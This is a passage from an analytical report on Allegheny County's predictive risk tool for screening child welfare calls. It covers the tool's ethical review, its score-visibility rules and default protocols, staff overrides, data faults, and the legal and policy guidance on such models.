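Dare and Gambrill contrast the AFST with predictive policing. If police stop young Black men more often because of bias, a model trained on those stops will recommend stopping more of them. They think the AFST is different because a high score leads to an investigation, which is meant to find out whether the family needs help and, if so, to provide it. This is the weakest part of their argument, because an investigation can add bias instead of correcting it. In Michigan, investigators accounted for most of the unwarranted racial gap in foster care placements. Many families also experience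 an investigation as a threat, even when the agency means to help.

The review led to several rules, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017). Screeners got three hours of training on what the score means and where it can mislead. The county hired two outside evaluators, one to study how staff used the tool and one to study its effects. It also adopted an official policy that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgment.

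The most important rule limits who sees the score. Dare and Gambrill recommended giving it only to people who have suitable training and need it to protect children. They worried about stigma and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. An investigator who knows a family's score might read a messy kitchen as neglect if the score is 20, or overlook a bruise if it is 2. The county decided that only screeners and their supervisors needed the score, and withholds it from investigators and the courts.

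The county did not follow the review's evidence on home visits. Dare and Gambrill cited the developers' finding that screeners became more inclined to close referrals about Black children when they had to make a preliminary home visit. But at the launch, the county lowered the age limit for automatic visits, so fewer families qualified for them, and it relied more on visits made at the staff's discretion.

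The county describes the reviewers as independent, but Dare had already worked with the lead developer, Vaithianathan, on a paper about ethical issues for Māori in the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*. He and Gambrill also accepted that predictive models are more accurate than any alternative, a year before the developers disclosed that their first accuracy figures were too high. The corrected figures don't overturn the comparison, but the review would have been more convincing if someone without ties to the project had checked it.

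### How the defaults changed

The county's rules on high and low scores have changed at least twice:

| | Investigate by default | Close by default |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Placement score of 18 or more ("mandatory screen-in") | No rule |
| Late 2018 | Highest score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 ("high-risk protocol") | Highest score of 10 or less, with every child 12 or older ("low-risk protocol") |
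| By April 2024 | Same | Highest score of 12 or less, with every child 7 or older |

Supervisors can override either default. Since 2018 the screener has seen the name of the protocol instead of a number when one applies.

The county set the cutoff for the high-risk default to catch as many children as possible who were at increased risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. Staff often overrode the default. While the first version was in use, they investigated 61 percent of the referrals marked as mandatory, compared with 47 percent of the other high-scoring ones, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The county concluded that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and said it was considering a stronger approach.

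One reason it gave for the overrides was that many high-scoring children were teenagers with long histories whose current problem didn't seem like abuse or neglect to the screener. Since the hospital records had linked high scores to injuries and self-harm, the county wondered whether it should direct these teenagers to other services, which might help them more than a stricter default or a closed referral.

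The low-risk default has since expanded considerably. Scores of 12 or less cover 60 percent of the children in the comparison group, though a smaller share of referrals. The expansion may spare more families an unnecessary investigation, but it also makes it more important to check for missed cases among children aged 7 to 11, because the earlier rule did not apply to them.

In 2019 the county was also thinking of showing scores to supervisors of investigations and to the manager who assigns them, because it believed too many high-risk cases still went without services. It had not done so by April 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

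The tool remains in use. At the end of October 2026, the county's web page still described it as supporting decisions on new reports.

### What the guidance recommends

Brett Drake, who led the 2023 study of racial gaps in reporting, and several colleagues proposed a short test in *A Practical Framework for Considering the Use of Predictive Risk Modeling in Child Welfare* (2020). Under this test, an agency should ask whether a model is more accurate than current practice, whether it is at least as ethical, and whether the agency has procedures for introducing and evaluating it before, during and after the launch. The first two questions compare the model with current practice, as Dare and Gambrill's approach does. They are useful for an agency that now relies on an untested checklist, but they don't specify who should decide whether a model is ethical.

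Allegheny's 2019 advice is more technical, and most of it came from mistakes. The developers had asked for about 1,000 variables, each with its own code, so finding an error in one meant checking and correcting many others. The code for some variables searched the county's tables of finished records, but during a call the information was still in temporary tables. These searches could miss information the county held, which may have contributed to the scoring fault, though the county doesn't make that connection.

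In an outside evaluator's surveys during the tool's first months, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. They told a supervisor, checked the records themselves or contacted technical staff, but the fault lasted until February 2019. The county later gave screeners a way to report odd scores within the tool and began building automatic alerts for unusual changes in the data.

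The county also learned to monitor what happens before anyone runs the tool. In late 2017, overwhelmed screeners began sorting calls into piles by how serious they sounded. They didn't run the AFST on some calls in the least serious pile until a week or two later, and those calls turned out to have high scores.

The civil liberties groups base their advice on their objections to the AFST's design. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both the ACLU and HRDAG, summarizes the objections as risk by association, overcollection of data and no way to amend past data. An agency that accepted these objections would stop giving a child the score of an older sibling, use fewer kinds of records, and either let families correct old entries or make the entries expire.

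Aislinn Conrad, a social work professor and former child protection investigator, published proposals in October 2026. According to the University of Iowa's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026), she proposes that agencies explain to families why a system flagged them, let them contest decisions, and audit the system for fairness before using it and regularly afterward. She would also rather use the technology to find families housing or childcare than to watch them more closely. Her paper offers a framework but doesn't test whether these safeguards work. Appeals in particular need testing, because a family can contest a wrong jail record far more easily than a weight in a formula.

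### Which rules are binding

Much of this guidance is not legally binding, but counties must follow civil rights law. The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to all state and local governments. Those that take federal money must also comply with section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers disability, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race. These laws prohibit discrimination in general terms and don't specify how a county should test a model or when it should disclose a score.

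The Hackneys' case may show how far they reach. WPXI reports that the couple's lawsuit names the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors, and accuses them of disability discrimination and due process violations. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss it, according to NCCPR (2026). The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't establish that the allegations are true. NCCPR expects the AFST to be "on trial" too, but a court could decide the case on what the caseworkers did without ruling on the tool. The group also doubts that the Justice Department's separate inquiry is still open, though it says it has no information.

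Pennsylvania law limits the AFST by requiring an investigation of every abuse referral and by making counties delete old reports, which the model can then no longer use. By the county's account, unfounded reports are kept for about 16 months, and founded ones for a little over five years or until the child turns 23. This partly answers the complaint about records that never expire, but the deletion rule doesn't cover the jail and probation records that the civil liberties groups objected to most.

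The main federal rules on AI apply to federal agencies, not to county hotlines. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. A county could still copy these requirements, which resemble Conrad's proposals.

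President Trump's executive order of November 2025, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, directs the federal health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI for recruiting and keeping foster caregivers, matching them with children and allocating federal money. It doesn't include screening hotline calls among those purposes, and it doesn't regulate county tools either. The 2026 issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families favors predictive models over checklists, but it is only advice.

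Local rules can be more specific. New York City, for example, requires its agencies to disclose their algorithmic tools every year.

### The evidence for each rule

Agencies and critics base some of the rules they recommend on research they cite. Other rules came before the research, or appeared separately from it, and are only consistent with it. In this table, "cited" means that a document recommending or defending the rule refers to the finding.

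| Rule | Supporting finding | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model on local data | Illinois's tool missed child deaths, and its local records had errors | Agree only |
| Keep families together when splitting the data | Siblings in both the training and test sets inflated the first AFST accuracy figures | Cited by the county in 2019, to correct its accuracy figure |
| Audit by race | A score of 20 meant different placement rates for Black and White children | Agree only |
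| Let staff override the score | Screeners investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low | Cited by the county in 2024, after the rule was in place |
| Hide the score after screening | Placements rose among high-risk children when Northampton's supervisors of investigations saw scores | Agree only; the rule came first |
| Hire outside evaluators | The Stanford evaluation found that some early gains in accuracy faded | Agree only; the rule came first |
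| Publish how the tool works | Screeners didn't know which data the score used | Cited by the county in 2024, in a broader case for transparency |
| Notify families and allow appeals | Wrong scores went uncorrected for two and a half years while families couldn't see them | Agree only |

The county's correction in the second row also contains a mistake. It cites Chouldechova and colleagues for an AUC of 70 percent, but in their paper that figure is for a regression with all 800 variables. Their copy of the AFST had an AUC of 74 percent.

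The finding on overrides supports only part of the rule, because a right to override protects a family only if someone is inclined to use it in that family's favor. Screeners did much less to correct scores that were too high than scores that were too low, and Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers in Colorado looked for faults in a score mostly when they disagreed with it.

The case for hiding scores is also less settled than the table may suggest. The extra placements in Northampton show that scores can influence what happens after screening, but they don't show that the influence was harmful. If those children were in danger, an agency that hides the score to get a fresh assessment of each family leaves some children less protected.

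### Where the guidance conflicts

Under Allegheny's policy, a score never overrides a worker's judgment, yet high-scoring referrals stay open by default, and a supervisor who wants to close one has to justify the decision in writing. Haim and Vaithianathan favor defaults because staff in the western county made so little use of the scores. Grimon and Mills found that a default might add little once teams can see the scores. A county could test whether a default helps by applying it to a random half of the referrals just above its cutoff and comparing later injuries in the two halves.

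Hiding scores from investigators conflicts with telling families about them. A mother who learns that she scored 19 may mention it to the investigator, and her lawyer may raise it in court. Douglas County, Colorado, chose to share scores on request, while Allegheny chose to withhold them. One compromise would be to disclose the score and the records behind it after the investigation closes. Families could then correct mistakes before the next referral, but not in time to affect the current one.

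People who want better predictions tend to want more records. Illinois, for example, responded to its tool's failure by trying to keep unproven allegations for longer. People worried about surveillance want fewer records, and the civil liberties groups want old ones to lose their influence. The groups' retraining of the AFST suggests that an agency can sometimes drop data with almost no loss of accuracy, so each agency should test this before assuming that it has to choose between accuracy and fewer records.

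The deepest disagreement is over whether to use these models at all. Allegheny County quotes Dare and Gambrill, who see "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure." NCCPR opposes the models altogether, and some of the parents and professionals interviewed by Stapleton and colleagues thought families should get the money instead. Allegheny's tool cost about $1.19 million to develop and evaluate, a third of it for the two outside evaluations. The county replies that many of the participants' worries did not appear justified and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of narrower racial gaps.

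That evidence might change some minds about bias, but it wouldn't address the objection that most investigations do more harm than good. People who hold that view think the agency should investigate far fewer families, and they see a better way of choosing them as a distraction. Dare and Gambrill would agree that accuracy is not enough, since their approval depends on effective services and adequate funding. But an agency that rejects a model still has to decide which calls to investigate. Oregon replaced its model with a checklist, and by Dare and Gambrill's reasoning the state should test the checklist for accuracy and fairness in the same way.
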